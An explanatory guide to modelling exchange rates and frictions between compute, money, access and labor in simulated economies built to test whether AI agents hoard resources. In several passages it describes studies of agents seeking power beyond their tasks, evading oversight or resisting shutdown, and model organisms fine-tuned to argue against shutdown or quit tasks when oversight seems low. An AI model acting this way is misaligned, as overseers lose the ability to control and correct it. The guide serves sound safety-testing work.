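# Modeling Exchange Rates and Conversion Frictions Between Compute, Money, Access and Labor

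## What a conversion model is and why accumulation tests need one

A conversion model is the part of a simulated economy that sets what an agent can turn each resource into, how much it gets per unit, and which fees, delays, limits or risks apply. Researchers build such economies to study how AI agents handle resources. An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that pursues a goal over many steps, such as buying things, running software, sending messages or hiring help. Many of these tests stem from the worry that, because money and computing power help with almost any goal, a capable system might collect them whatever its goal is and leave people with less control over it.

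In an invented example, an agent runs a small data-analysis business inside a simulation. It delivers the work its designers asked for and finishes the run with 450 unused hours of computing time in its account. One reader of the log calls this hoarding, because the agent kept acquiring hours the job did not need. Another calls it prudence, because orders might have surged and new hours might have taken days to arrive. A third points out that the simulation has no action for selling hours, so an agent that bought too many early on had to keep them.

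The log fits all three accounts, so a reader has to choose between them by looking at the conversions, the actions in which an agent gives up or uses one resource to obtain another. The reader needs to know whether the agent could have sold the hours and at what loss, how long a new purchase took, and whether the hours expired. If the agent had no work left and could have sold at a small loss, it is fair to say it was hoarding. If it had no way to sell, the figure of 450 reflects the actions the simulation allowed more than the agent's character. The agent's written reasoning alone does not settle the question, because "keep some hours in reserve" makes sense if deliveries are slow but not if they are instant.

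In *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?*, Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun (2026) put 100 language-model agents in a closed simulated town and gave 5,000 rupees each to 20 of them, chosen at random. After 311 simulated hours, those 20 agents still held 96.7% of the money. Two separate estimates put the share they spent at 3–4%, and neither was distinguishable from zero. Human households typically spend 20–50% of a windfall. Regmi and colleagues conclude that the agents are savers rather than spenders.

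The agents may have preferred to keep the money, or they may have had little to spend it on. The only purchase among the actions the paper names is buy_food, and an agent that has eaten may have little reason to buy more. A human household can also spend a windfall on a new roof or use it to pay off an old debt. Testing which explanation is right would require repeating the grant with more things for the agents to buy. The rules are unlikely to fully explain the result, though, because in other runs the team kept the town and the tools fixed but swapped the language model, and every outcome they measured changed.

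### What counts as more than the task required

An accumulation finding is a claim that an agent gathered more resources than its task required. *SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) put seven leading models in charge of Linux machines across 2,800 tasks. It defined the "minimum necessary" resources and permissions for a task and measured the gap between that minimum and what the model took. The paper counts taking more than the minimum as power-seeking, along with evading oversight and resisting shutdown. The AI judges that read the logs tended to flag too much, and after correcting for their errors, the paper put the rate of power-seeking at between 0 and about 5% per model. Azarm and colleagues note that a judge faces the same ambiguity as the model about what a task requires.

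On a Linux machine, the minimum a task requires is often obvious. One of the tasks asks for a new user with read-only access to a log folder, which an agent can set up without giving itself unlimited administrator rights. In an economy, the minimum depends on prices and delivery times. If the analysis business uses 150 hours of compute a day and a new order takes three days to arrive, it needs a stock of 450 hours to keep running until the next delivery. If delivery were instant, the necessary stock would be zero, even with the same agent, task and closing balance.

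In *Sandboxes and Testbeds*, a call for research proposals, the Cooperative AI Foundation asks for realistic economic constraints and a principled account of when to trust conclusions from a simulation. A study cannot give such an account of its findings about accumulation without a conversion model.

### Money, compute, access and labor

Money is the easiest of the four resources to model. An agent can store it, split it and give it to anyone who will take it, and apart from inflation it keeps its value until it is spent.

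Compute is a flow, the work that a chip can do during an hour. *Spot Markets for AI Inference* (2026) points out that a provider of accelerators, the specialized chips that run AI models, cannot store an unused hour and sell it later. The agent's 450 hours must therefore be a claim on future hours, such as prepaid credit or a reservation. Such a claim has terms, including an expiry date, a provider who has to honor it, and perhaps a ban on transfer. A simulation that only keeps a running total of hours lets the agent store compute for free and so treats it like money.

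Compute is also less uniform than money. In August 2026 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the US derivatives regulator, asked for comments on financial contracts tied to compute. According to Mondaq's *CFTC Seeks Comment On Listing Of Compute Derivatives* (2026), the regulator noted that compute may still lack fungibility (interchangeable units), standardization and enough trading for a liquid market.

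Access is the ability to use a system or service, through a permission or a credential such as a password or key. Using access does not use it up. It is useful because it makes conversions possible. An agent with a cloud account can turn money into compute, and an agent with a seller's account on a marketplace can turn work into money. The issuer can also revoke access all at once. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, a Google DeepMind paper, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) propose that a market for AI agents should respond to a breach of trust by revoking the agent's identity credentials and freezing the assets it has put up as a deposit, so an agent could lose its access and part of its money at the same time.

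Labor is work done by hired people or AI systems. An agent can't store labor. It has to produce or hire labor when a job comes up, and can keep only the results, such as a finished report or a working program. Tomašev and colleagues describe agents buying skills from other agents, and groups of agents outsourcing narrow or physical tasks to humans. Since AI labor runs on compute, a simulation that treats the two as separate resources risks counting the same compute twice.

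### Conversions that run one way

An agent with cash and an account can usually get compute with little trouble, because providers rent out chips by the hour, though the price varies. Semafor's *the future of ai is an ai futures market* reported in May 2026 that the hourly cost of Nvidia's Blackwell chip had doubled since February.

Compute is harder to turn back into money. Its holder can use it to run a service that someone will pay for, such as translation or data analysis, or resell the raw hours if there is a market that accepts them. In Bloomberg's *The AI Boom Needs a Market for Compute* (2025), Kelly Littlepage, chief executive of OneChronos, names the inability to resell as one of the things that can really hurt an asset's value. According to the article, every buyer of compute becomes a potential reseller once spot markets (markets for immediate delivery) are in place.

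Credentials are even harder to price. A stolen password might give an agent access to a bank account or a compute cluster, but each use leaves traces. If the agent is discovered, it loses that access and may lose whatever it gained. A model that assigns a credential only a cash price omits this risk, which restrains the agent from using it.

Some simulations may let agents exchange compute, money, access and labor freely at fixed prices. In those simulations, 450 unused compute hours are as good as cash, and an agent that keeps them is just saving. If compute is harder to turn back into money than to buy, the same hours may be worth almost nothing to an agent without customers.

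### Why an agent may hold what it does not use

A resource can be worth holding because of what it may later become, which economists call option value. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) presents a small example from Turner and colleagues' 2021 work. An agent moves between rooms and cannot go back. It can shut down, go left or go right, and the rooms on the right leave it the most choices later. On Turner's measure, going right gives the agent the most power and shutting down gives it the least. Averaged over many possible goals, the best course tends to avoid dead ends.

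Spare compute can keep choices open in the same way, but only under certain conditions. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) states them: if an agent keeps every plan it already had, each plan keeps its value, and adding plans uses no time or other resources, then its best available plan cannot get worse. Acquiring resources in practice seldom meets these conditions, because it takes time, changes the surroundings and may lead other people to respond. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) similarly concedes that assuming money, energy and compute help with any end at all involves quite a bit of idealization.

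The option value of a holding therefore depends on frictions, meaning anything that makes a conversion worse than its quoted rate. Hours that expire tonight have no option value once the day's work is over, but hours that stay valid for a year may have a lot if new orders arrive late.

The timing of a measurement also matters. In *Scaling Empowered Agents* (2026), agents in a survival game called Crafter learned to maximize empowerment, roughly their control over what happens next. They quickly gathered many materials, then used them to build houses and craft tools. A recording that stopped before the building and crafting began would have shown only accumulation. These agents were trained to seek control, so their behavior illustrates option value but is poor evidence about agents with ordinary jobs. In Regmi and colleagues' town, the ranking of agents by wealth seemed almost fixed after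 two weeks, with a correlation of 0.964 between start and finish. In the only run that lasted 26 weeks, the correlation dropped to 0.752.

### Hoarders built on purpose

To check whether a test for hoarding works, researchers need to try it on a system known to hoard. A model organism is an AI system that safety researchers have deliberately built or trained to show a suspected failure so that they can study it. *Model Organisms of Misalignment*, a 2023 essay from Anthropic, argues for this line of research. Evan Hubinger, in the talk *Alignment Stress-Testing at Anthropic*, compares it to mouse studies, where scientists create an example of a disease in the lab to understand it.

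The essay also ranks such demonstrations by realism. At the low end, a model shows the failure after explicit training or prompting, which proves only that the behavior is possible. At the high end, the failure appears even though the developers designed the training to discourage it, which is evidence about how likely it is in practice. An agent that hoards because of a prompt praising hoarding belongs at the low end, but it can still be used to check the instrument.

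*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes five model organisms, all versions of the small model Qwen3-8B that misbehave only when the system prompt suggests low oversight. One argues against shutting AI systems down, and another quits partway through a list of tasks. Each has a control trained on the same prompts with well-behaved answers. None of the five gathers resources. A model organism that hoards resources, paired with a similar control, would let a builder test the economy itself. If the two models end up with similar holdings because neither can buy or sell much, the economy has too few conversions to reveal the difference between them.

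### Sealed economies and permeable ones

How much of this the builder has to supply depends on how closed the economy is. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) use the term sandbox economy for a set of linked digital markets where AI agents transact with one another. They sort these economies by origin (designed, or emerging as agents spread) and by permeability, the extent to which the sandbox and the human economy affect each other. They think the world is drifting toward an accidental and highly permeable one. Accumulation tests use the opposite kind, a simulated economy designed on purpose and closed off from the real one, in which researchers observe how AI agents act.

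Tomašev and colleagues point out that an impermeable sandbox would contain exploitative behavior that becomes real fraud in a permeable one. They cite the 2010 "flash crash", widely blamed on automated trading, as a warning of the harm that could spread outside the sandbox.

Sealing the simulation also removes everything outside it that sets exchange rates. No customer pays for the agent's analysis, no cloud provider quotes a price, no worker turns down a low offer, and no bank's fraud team notices a stolen login. The builder has to add each of these back. Anything the builder forgets becomes free, impossible or riskless in the simulation, and the agent will act accordingly.

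*Virtual Agent Economies* calls a fully impermeable sandbox "useless" for an economy that is supposed to do useful work, since agents must at some point deal with people and businesses that use ordinary money. The sandbox's designers might, for instance, let agents exchange their own currency for a compute budget. *Distributional AGI Safety*, from much the same group, grants that full insulation protects best but says that it "limits economic realism", and favors a sandbox in which designers define, monitor and gate every channel in and out. A hoarding test can be fully sealed because it has no outside customers to serve, but the seal still makes it less realistic.

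Agents may also create some of the missing conversions themselves. In *AI Agent Economics* (2026), agents had limited resources and constantly needed energy. They exchanged resources and negotiated access to opportunities without explicit economic instructions. A builder therefore cannot assume that agents use only the conversions on the official list.

### The order of the work

To build a conversion model, the builder first draws a graph with resources as points and every possible conversion as an arrow, including those that agents might arrange among themselves. The builder then gives each arrow a rate and frictions, based on evidence such as rental prices, wages, what customers pay and how quickly companies notice a stolen credential. The builder needs those rates to value mixed holdings in one unit and to say what the 450 hours were worth to the agent that held them. To run the test,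 the builder adds or removes conversions or changes their rates, runs the simulation again, and checks whether the hours still accumulate.

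## Writing the conversions as a graph with rates, limits and losses

Graphs with resources as points and conversions as arrows have a well-developed mathematics. In an ordinary flow network, everything that enters an arrow comes out at the other end. In a generalized flow network, each arrow multiplies what enters it by a gain factor. *A strongly polynomial algorithm for generalized flow maximization* (Végh, 2013) mentions that this factor can represent leakage, theft or currency exchange. In the currency case, the points are currencies and the factors are exchange rates. Dollars, GPU-hours and jobs can replace the currencies.

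The data-analysis business with 450 unused hours can serve as an example, using illustrative numbers throughout. A real study would have to take GPU prices and acceptance rates from evidence. A GPU-hour, meaning one hour on one of the chips that run AI models, costs $3.00, arrives three days after the order, and is enough for two attempts at a job. A marketplace pays $20 for each job the customer accepts and keeps a 10% fee, so the agent receives $18. A rejected job pays nothing. The marketplace allows each seller 300 attempts a day, enough to use up 150 GPU-hours.

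### The data for each arrow

| Field | Buying compute | Doing jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | $3.00 per GPU-hour | Half a GPU-hour per attempt |
| Output | GPU-hours | $18 per accepted job |
| Rate | 0.33 GPU-hours per dollar | $1.80 per GPU-hour at 5% acceptance, $3.60 at 10% |
| Fixed fee | None | None |
| Delay | Three days | Same day |
| Capacity per day | No limit | 300 attempts |
| Success probability | 100% | 5% or 10% |
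| Gates | Cloud account | Marketplace seller's account |
| Side effects | None | None |

The rate already includes the marketplace's 10% fee because the fee is proportional to the amount converted. A fixed fee needs its own field. The builder also has to decide whether a capacity limit applies to each agent or to all agents together, since agents have a reason to compete for shared capacity.

The simulation should draw the result of each attempt at random instead of folding the success probability into the rate. At 10% acceptance, a GPU-hour returns $3.60 on average, but an agent that can afford only one hour gets two attempts, and both fail 81% of the time. If the simulation pays out the average, a small agent can never go broke through bad luck, and the benefit of keeping a reserve is understated.

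A gate is something an agent must hold for a conversion to happen but does not use up, such as a seller's account. Listing the account as an input would make the agent lose it after the first job, while leaving it out would let any agent sell. The account also needs its own arrows to show how an agent gets it (by registering, passing an identity check or buying it from another agent) and how the agent can lose it. The arrows open to an agent depend on which gates it holds. Ten gates give 1,024 combinations, and each may leave a different set of arrows open.

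A conversion's side effects are the changes it makes to other holdings or other arrows. A job run on a stolen credential brings in money and raises the detection hazard, the chance per unit of time that someone discovers the use and the agent loses the access. A large purchase may raise the price for the next buyer.

### Why one number per pair fails

A table with one exchange rate for each pair of resources would let the agent return a GPU-hour for the $3.00 it paid, although nobody in the example buys hours back. Flow software can lead to the same mistake. The algorithms in Végh's paper add a reverse arrow, at the inverse rate, wherever a plan already sends something along an arrow. These reverse arrows let the algorithms cancel part of a plan they are still working out. An agent couldn't make these trades, so the arrows don't belong in the simulation's list of actions.

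Rates also worsen with volume. *Convex Network Flows* (Diamandis, Angeris and Edelman, 2024) replaces the fixed factor with a concave function, so each further unit of input brings in no more than the last, and usually less. Some automated exchanges for crypto-assets work this way. *On the Just-In-Time Discovery of Profit-Generating Transactions in DeFi Protocols* (Zhou, Qin and colleagues, 2021) describes the most common pricing rule, in which the exchange holds a pool of two assets and keeps the product of the two amounts constant. If a pool held 1,000 GPU-hours and $3,000, the price would start at $3.00 per GPU-hour. A buyer who paid $300 would get 91 hours at about $3.30 each, while one who paid $3,000 would get 500 hours at $6.00 each.

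This restrains an agent only if the simulation records earlier purchases. If the price drops back to $3.00 after every order, the agent can split one large order into many small ones and never pay more.

Some conversions need several inputs at once. Suppose each attempt at a job took ten minutes of a human reviewer's time as well as half a GPU-hour. Drawing one arrow from compute to jobs and another from labor to jobs would incorrectly let the agent produce jobs from either alone. The builder needs a single conversion with two inputs, whose output is the smaller of the number of jobs the compute allows and the number the reviewer's time allows. Diamandis and colleagues use a hypergraph for this, a graph in which one edge can join more than two points.

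Adding a second input to a conversion turns the model from a network flow into a general linear program (a problem of finding the best plan under linear limits). Flow networks with gains correspond to linear programs in which each activity involves at most two resources. A second input raises that to three, and Végh notes that every linear program can be rewritten so that each activity involves at most three. Standard software still solves these problems, but the shortcuts designed for graphs no longer apply.

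### Updating the holdings

An agent's holdings form a vector, a list with one number for each resource. Each day the simulation updates it as follows:

```
h(t+1) = h(t) − Σ_j [ a_j·n_j(t) + f_j·(1 if n_j(t) > 0, else 0) ]
              + Σ_j b_j·s_j(t − d_j)
              + e(t)
```

Here h(t) is the vector on day t, and j runs over the conversions. The agent runs conversion j n_j times, each run takes inputs a_j, and f_j is the fixed fee. Each success yields b_j after d_j days, so the outputs arriving on day t come from the s_j successes among runs started d_j days earlier. The last term, e(t), covers everything that enters from outside or leaves, including hours that expire.

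For instance, the agent starts a day with $1,000 and 450 GPU-hours. It makes 300 attempts, customers accept 15 of them, and it orders another 150 hours for $450. The jobs bring in $270 and use 150 hours. The agent ends the day with $820 and 300 hours, plus the 150 ordered hours that haven't arrived yet.

The simulation needs to record those 150 hours separately until they arrive. If it records only delivered hours, $450 seems to vanish for three days, and if it counts ordered hours as delivered, the agent seems able to use compute it doesn't yet have. A reviewer checking whether an agent is stockpiling has to be able to distinguish ordered hours from delivered ones.

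The procedure for one conversion can be short:

```
function convert(agent, arrow, n, day):
    if agent lacks any of arrow.gates:           refuse and log
    if arrow.used[day] + n > arrow.capacity:     refuse and log
    cost = n * arrow.inputs + arrow.fixed_fee
    if agent.holdings < cost in any resource:    refuse and log

    agent.holdings   -= cost
    arrow.used[day]  += n
    successes = random_binomial(n, arrow.success_probability)
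    output    = arrow.output(successes)
    schedule delivery of output to agent on day + arrow.delay
    apply arrow.side_effects
    log(day, agent, arrow, n, cost, successes, output)
```

All the checks run before any holdings change, so a refused conversion leaves them unchanged. *From Economic Agents to Agentic Economies* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) includes the same step in its plan for building simulated economies, where validators check whether an action is feasible before the market mechanism executes it. The plan also places the accounting rules in the environment, outside the agents. A language model should not acquire $500 just by writing "I sold 100 hours for $500."

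The log of refusals is worth keeping because an agent that tried to sell its compute 200 times and was refused each time ends with the same balance as one that never tried. In the simulated town that Regmi and colleagues built, 94–97% of the agents' invitations to talk failed, mostly with the message that the agent was already in too many conversations. The researchers attribute this to a limit they had set themselves and do not treat it as evidence about the models' social abilities. Without the log, a reader could similarly mistake the effect of an economic limit for the agents' own behavior.

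### Round trips and the loop factor

*Generalized Flows over Time* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies networks in which every arrow has a gain, a capacity and a transit time. Along a path, the gains multiply and the times add. When the path returns to the resource it started from, the product of the gains is the loop factor, the amount one unit becomes after the round trip.

In the example, a dollar buys a third of a GPU-hour, which supports two thirds of an attempt. At 5% acceptance, that yields one thirtieth of an accepted job, worth $0.60. The loop factor is therefore 0.6, and it rises to 1.2 at 10% acceptance. The agent breaks even at an acceptance rate of 3/36, or 8.3%, when two attempts bring in the $3.00 that the GPU-hour costs.

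The choice of units doesn't change the loop factor. Végh describes changing the unit at one point of the network, say from pounds to pennies, and adjusting the gains to match. If the builder measures compute in GPU-minutes, the first rate becomes 60 times larger and the next 60 times smaller, so the loop factor is still 0.6.

At 5% acceptance, the loop factor is 0.6, so the agent loses 40 cents of every dollar it puts through the loop, and a reader may reasonably ask why it keeps buying compute. At 10%, buying makes ordinary business sense. The agent has already paid for the hours it owns, and even at 5% each one brings in $1.80 on average if used and nothing if it expires. With 450 hours in its account at 5% acceptance, the agent therefore does best to stop buying and use the hours it has.

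Even when the loop factor is above 1, a limit on one conversion can stop profit from growing. Suppose that hours arrive at once, acceptance is 10%, and every day brings the average result. An agent that starts with $150 and reinvests everything has $180 after one day and $216 after two. With no limit on jobs, it would have about $35,600 after thirty days. But the marketplace allows only 300 attempts a day, so the agent can use at most 150 hours of compute a day, which cost $450. From the eighth day its profit stays at $90 a day, and after thirty days it has about $2,600. More compute would not increase its income. If the agent keeps buying more than 150 hours a day, profit no longer explains the purchases, but caution might.

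Delay also slows the growth. If delivery takes three days, only ten round trips fit in thirty days, and $150 grows to about $930 even with no limit on jobs.

*Empirical Analysis of Indirect Internal Conversions in Cryptocurrency Exchanges* (2020) gives a formula for the largest amount that can go once around a longer loop. The builder divides each step's limit by the product of the rates before it and takes the smallest result. In the example, the only limit is the 300 attempts, and each dollar supports two thirds of an attempt, so the largest amount is $450.

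### Searching for profitable loops

An economy with a few resources has so few loops that the builder can multiply the rates around each one by hand. The number of possibilities grows quickly with the size of the economy. Zhou and colleagues counted about 10^150 possible sequences of 96 trading actions, with no action repeated.

Logarithms make the search manageable because they turn a product into a sum. The builder weights each arrow by minus the logarithm of its rate. A loop then has a factor above 1 exactly when its weights add up to less than zero. *Concave Generalized Flows with Applications to Market Equilibria* (2011) states this equivalence for flow networks in general. In the example at 5% acceptance, the weights are 1.099 for buying compute, −0.693 for turning hours into attempts, 2.996 for acceptance and −2.890 for payment. They sum to 0.511, so the loop loses money. At 10% acceptance,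 the acceptance weight drops to 2.303 and the sum to −0.182, so the loop makes a profit.

The Bellman–Ford algorithm finds such negative loops without listing them all:

1. Give every resource a distance of zero.
2. Go through all the arrows. Wherever the distance at an arrow's start plus its weight is lower than the distance at its end, replace the distance at the end with the lower value and note which arrow was responsible.
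3. Repeat this pass as many times as there are resources.
4. If the last pass still lowered a distance, there is a profitable loop. Following the noted arrows backwards leads to it.

If the distances settle, there is no profitable loop, and the distances can be turned into prices at which no single conversion makes a gain. The search takes a number of steps proportional to the number of resources times the number of arrows. Zhou and colleagues ran a version of it on 25 crypto-assets joined by 94 arrows. This search and the search for the best amounts to trade together took 6.43 seconds on average, quick enough to act before the next block of transactions.

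A builder should run this search before letting any agents into the economy. If the economy has an unintended profitable loop, agents may accumulate money only because they found the builder's mistake. The worst case is a profitable loop with no delay and no limit, which lets an agent make any amount of money within one step. Chen and colleagues exclude such loops from their model as physically unrealistic.

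### Where the shortcut breaks

The search uses one fixed rate per arrow, so it has the same weaknesses as the single-number table. Zhou and colleagues used the spot price, which holds only for a tiny trade, and had to rebuild the graph after each transaction. Taking loops in the order they were found also cost them money. In one case, taking a loop worth 0.11 ether (the currency of the Ethereum blockchain) moved prices enough to spoil another worth 0.20 ether.

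Side effects can completely hide a profitable loop from a search. Zhou and colleagues reconstruct a February 2020 attack, worth about $480,000, on the trading platform bZx. At the starting prices, a round trip between the two crypto-assets returned only 0.75 times the starting amount. The attacker first placed a trade that returned nothing directly but moved the price enough to make the round trip profitable. The team's loop search missed this strategy, but they found it with a theorem prover, a program that checks whether any plan can satisfy a set of logical conditions. A builder can therefore rely on a search that finds no profitable loop only to the extent that the conversions don't affect one another.

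Fixed fees make the result depend on the amount. If the compute provider charged $5 per order, then at 10% acceptance an agent that spent x dollars, including the fee, would get back 1.2 × (x − 5) dollars. It would lose money on orders below $30 and gain on larger ones, and with $5 or less it would get no compute. *Shortest path and maximum flow problems in planar flow networks* (Mirzaei and Kfoury, 2016) shows that a variant of Bellman–Ford, run backwards from the destination, can find the smallest starting amount from which anything arrives. Finding the cheapest route is much harder, partly because a section of the best route may not be the best route between its own endpoints. Fixed fees favor agents that are already rich, and a reader who ignores the fees may attribute the growing gap between rich and poor agents to the agents' character.

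The search can still find loops when conversions have delays, but the delays change which loop is best. A loop that returns 1.2 times its input after three days grows by about 6% a day. A loop that returns 1.1 times its input every day is better, since it returns 1.33 times after three days. To compare loops, the builder can raise each loop's return factor to the power of one over its length in days. The builder has to account for capacity separately, because even a high-return loop hardly matters if it can take only $10 a day.

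When conversions need joint inputs, there may be no closed path to search for. The builder can instead use a linear program to find how often to run each conversion so that money rises and no other resource falls. Zhou and colleagues gave their theorem prover the similar goal of increasing one chosen asset while leaving the rest of the portfolio unchanged.

That goal avoids the need to compare the values of different assets. *If It Walks Like an Arbitrage* (2026), on detecting such trades in blockchain records, counts a sequence of trades as profit only if it ends in the asset it started from. A trader who ends up with something else needs outside prices to tell whether that was a gain. Similarly, whether an agent gained or lost by turning $1,000 into 400 GPU-hours depends on their liquidation value, the money they would bring if converted now. The paper's definition also leaves execution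 costs for a separate check, but a conversion model should include them in the rates before the search begins.

### What an agent can reach by a deadline

What an agent can still do with its holdings depends on the time left in the simulation. The reachable set contains every holdings vector the agent could have by the deadline, given what it holds now.

To calculate it, the builder copies the graph once for each day. An arrow with a three-day delay then runs from money on Monday to compute on Thursday. Keeping a resource is represented by an arrow from that resource to itself a day later, which Chen and colleagues call a holdover arc. In their network, holdover arcs have no limits or losses. That suits money, but compute hours that expire should have holdover arcs only up to the expiry date.

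With the running numbers, suppose the agent has 450 hours and no cash, and the simulation stops after two more working days. The marketplace's limit lets it use 300 hours, which bring in $540 on average at 5% acceptance. It cannot convert the remaining 150 hours into money in time. A reviewer who suspects hoarding should first subtract those 150 hours from the final balance, then ask why the agent bought them so late. An order placed in the last three days would not arrive before the simulation ends.

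Chen and colleagues prove that finding the best plan exactly is NP-hard, so nobody knows a method that stays fast for every large network. The difficulty comes largely from long horizons measured in small units of time. An economy with five resources and thirty days has only 150 points, which ordinary software can handle if the conversions are linear. For longer horizons, Chen and colleagues use coarser time steps, such as minutes instead of seconds, and accept a slightly less exact answer.

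Chen and colleagues also prove that hoarding is never necessary in their model, where rates and limits are fixed and nothing is random. There is always a best plan that stores resources only at the start or the end. For example, an agent that knows it will need 150 hours every day can order 150 hours a day, three days ahead, and start each morning with only what that day requires. It then has 450 hours on order but no spare stock.

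If the builder fixes demand, price and delivery time and tells the agent so, the agent loses most of its innocent reasons to keep a reserve. Any reserve it builds is then better evidence of hoarding, although the economy is less realistic. If the builder makes demand random, a reserve may be good planning, so the test needs an estimate of how large the reserve should be.

### Checking the books

These calculations mean little if resources can appear from nowhere. In an ordinary flow network, as Diamandis and colleagues show, the net flows over all points add up to zero. A conversion graph has no such total, since dollars and GPU-hours can't be added together. The builder therefore has to check separately that each resource's closing balance equals its opening balance plus everything that came in, minus everything that went out. If the ledger shows that the agent started with no compute, received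 1,950 GPU-hours, used 1,500 and let none expire, the balance must be 450. A balance of 460 means the simulation created ten hours or someone forgot to log a delivery.

For this check to work, the builder must declare every place where a resource may enter (a source) or leave (a sink). The simulation must log each transaction when it happens. Separate code must then recompute the balances from the log, because a program with an error will usually repeat it when it checks itself.

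Regmi and colleagues' town comes close to this standard for money. Tourists' spending enters through one external account and money leaves through a government account, both of which have ledgers. The government account also paid out the 5,000-rupee grants, so it was both a source and a sink. A TypeScript validator checked each run as it finished, and a Python validator recalculated every headline number from the exported data. The Python validator's most demanding test required the change in each agent's wallet and bank balance to exactly match the signed sum of that agent's own transactions, and all 91 runs passed. The reported total of money also matched the separately computed sum of the agents' balances at each of 41,328 hourly records.

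That second match is weaker than it looks, because the total covers only the agents' wallets and bank accounts, while businesses in the paper also hold their own cash and bank balances. A rupee created by mistake in a shop's till would not change the agents' total until the shop paid it to an agent. Anyone who copies the check should include every account that can hold money.

Two of the Python validator's 19 checks did not always pass. A measure of inequality in the live summary drifted slightly in 63 runs because the program read the world state at export, when another run might already have changed it. Saving the balances and the summary at the same time would prevent this.

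The other failure concerned compute. Regmi and colleagues kept two counts of tokens, the pieces of text that a language model reads and writes, and the counts disagreed in all 18 runs that used the model gpt-oss-20b. One counter included malformed replies that the system had discarded, while the ledger of individual calls left them out. Tokens were only a running cost of the experiment, so the mismatch did not affect the economic results. In an economy where agents buy and spend compute, the same mismatch would let an agent use compute without paying for it.

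## Setting the price at which money buys compute

In the example, the agent pays an invented price of $3.00 per GPU-hour. A builder looking for a real price will find several for the same chip in the same week, and whether the agent's purchases make sense can depend on which one the builder chooses.

EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives two mid-October prices for Nvidia's H100, an older chip that many AI companies still rent. An index of completed rentals at neoclouds (smaller cloud companies that specialize in AI chips) stood at $2.74 an hour. The median advertised rate was $3.53, across 36 listings from 34 providers. If customers accept 9% of the agent's jobs, so that each GPU-hour brings in $3.24 on average, the agent makes money at the completed-rental price of $2.74 but loses money at the advertised price of $3.53.

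EconoTimes names neither publisher, which makes the methods hard to check, and it warns against comparing the two amounts directly. The transaction index gives more weight to large rentals, while the listings are for on-demand use, so part of the gap may be a volume discount. A small agent that rents by the hour probably pays closer to the advertised rate.

### Which price to use

Advertised prices are easy to collect but slow to change. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), from a research firm that also helps AI companies find chips to rent, explains that on-demand providers usually set a price and rarely change it. When demand rises, more of their chips are in use, but the price may stay flat for months and then jump. There is also no guarantee that anyone rents at the posted rate.

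Spot prices are for spare capacity, so they change with demand and can be far from the typical price. In early 2026, according to SemiAnalysis, customers were competing to pay Amazon's cloud $14 an hour for a B200, one of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. In April, *The Beginning of Scarcity in AI* (Tunguz, 2026) put the rental price of a Blackwell chip at $4.08 an hour.

A builder wants transaction prices because they record what customers actually paid, but the largest deals are private. Semafor notes that the index companies Silicon Data and Ornn cannot see the contracts of the biggest companies, such as Google and Meta, and use the more volatile spot prices of smaller neoclouds. A competitor, Compute Desk (2026), says it builds its indices from verified private deals for bulk reserved capacity.

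In SemiAnalysis's monthly survey of more than 100 market participants, the price of a one-year H100 contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. The middle half of prices ran from $2.00 to $2.70 in March and from $2.10 to $2.70 in April.

The same firm also publishes a composite H100 index that mixes cloud prices with its contract survey. Between October and March, the one-year price rose by 38% while the composite fell from $2.84 to $2.80, and a more recent reading is $2.82. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* helps explain the steadiness. The composite gives the largest clouds the most weight, rejects implausible jumps and temporarily carries old prices forward when a source stops reporting. A builder who took price swings from this index would give the agent a much less volatile market than the one contract buyers faced.

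A lower contract price doesn't necessarily help a small buyer. The agent uses 150 GPU-hours a day, a little more than six chips running around the clock. If it has to rent a full node of eight, it pays for 192 GPU-hours a day. At $2.35 per GPU-hour, the node costs $451.20 a day, or $3.01 for each hour the agent uses. The contract would cost about $165,000 over the year. SemiAnalysis's prices are based on the customer paying 25% in advance, which would be about $41,000 here, but the agent has only $1,000.

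The builder also shouldn't assume a constant discount for long contracts. In January 2026 SemiAnalysis put on-demand H100s at $2.20 to $3.00 and one-year contracts at $1.50 to $2.05. SalesTechStar's *Silicon Data Unveils First GPU Forward Curve* reports early data in which long contracts were not meaningfully cheaper than on-demand rental. The on-demand and contract prices should come from the same date, and preferably from the same publisher.

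An on-demand price suits the example, and $3.00 is a reasonable value because it lies between the two October measures. A simulation of an AI company that rents thousands of chips should start from contract prices.

### When money cannot buy compute

A price series does not record failed attempts to buy. When SemiAnalysis looked for 64 H100s or H200s in early 2026, half the providers it asked were completely sold out. Its price history marks on-demand H100s as sold out from February through April. Customers who already had on-demand machines kept them even after prices rose, because they might not get them back if they released them.

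Waiting didn't necessarily help either, since SemiAnalysis reported that customers had already booked all the capacity due to come online before August or September. Most large neoclouds preferred contracts of at least a year, and some of the biggest no longer rented out single nodes. Providers could also ask for larger prepayments and choose start dates that suited them.

A simulation that always sells compute at the market price leaves all of this out. The agent can replace any hour it gives up, so keeping a reserve looks pointless. But an agent that kept unused hours in the market of early 2026 would have been doing what many human customers did. A reviewer who sees a simulated agent hold on to 450 hours should check whether it had ever tried to buy compute and failed.

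### Identity and payment checks

A provider that doesn't know who is behind an order may also refuse it, even if the agent has enough money. Large clouds such as Amazon Web Services ask new customers for a payment card and a phone number. They also limit how many GPU machines a new account can start until they approve a higher quota.

Government requirements are harder to model. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud providers to verify the identity of foreign customers, but a proposal is not binding. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission has so far only asked questions. Its *Request for Comment on the Listing of Compute Derivatives Contracts* (2026) asks whether compute markets raise heightened concerns about money laundering and knowing one's customers. A builder who includes a legal requirement should check which rules apply in the simulated country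 and year.

Machine payment systems make it easier to pay. With x402, a protocol that the crypto company Coinbase introduced in 2025, a server answers a program's request with a price. The program sends a signed payment in stablecoins, which are crypto-assets pegged to a currency such as the dollar, and the server delivers what the program requested. The program doesn't need a card or an account with the seller. But the payment shows only that someone controls a wallet with money in it, so a provider that wants or is required to identify its customers must still ask who they are.

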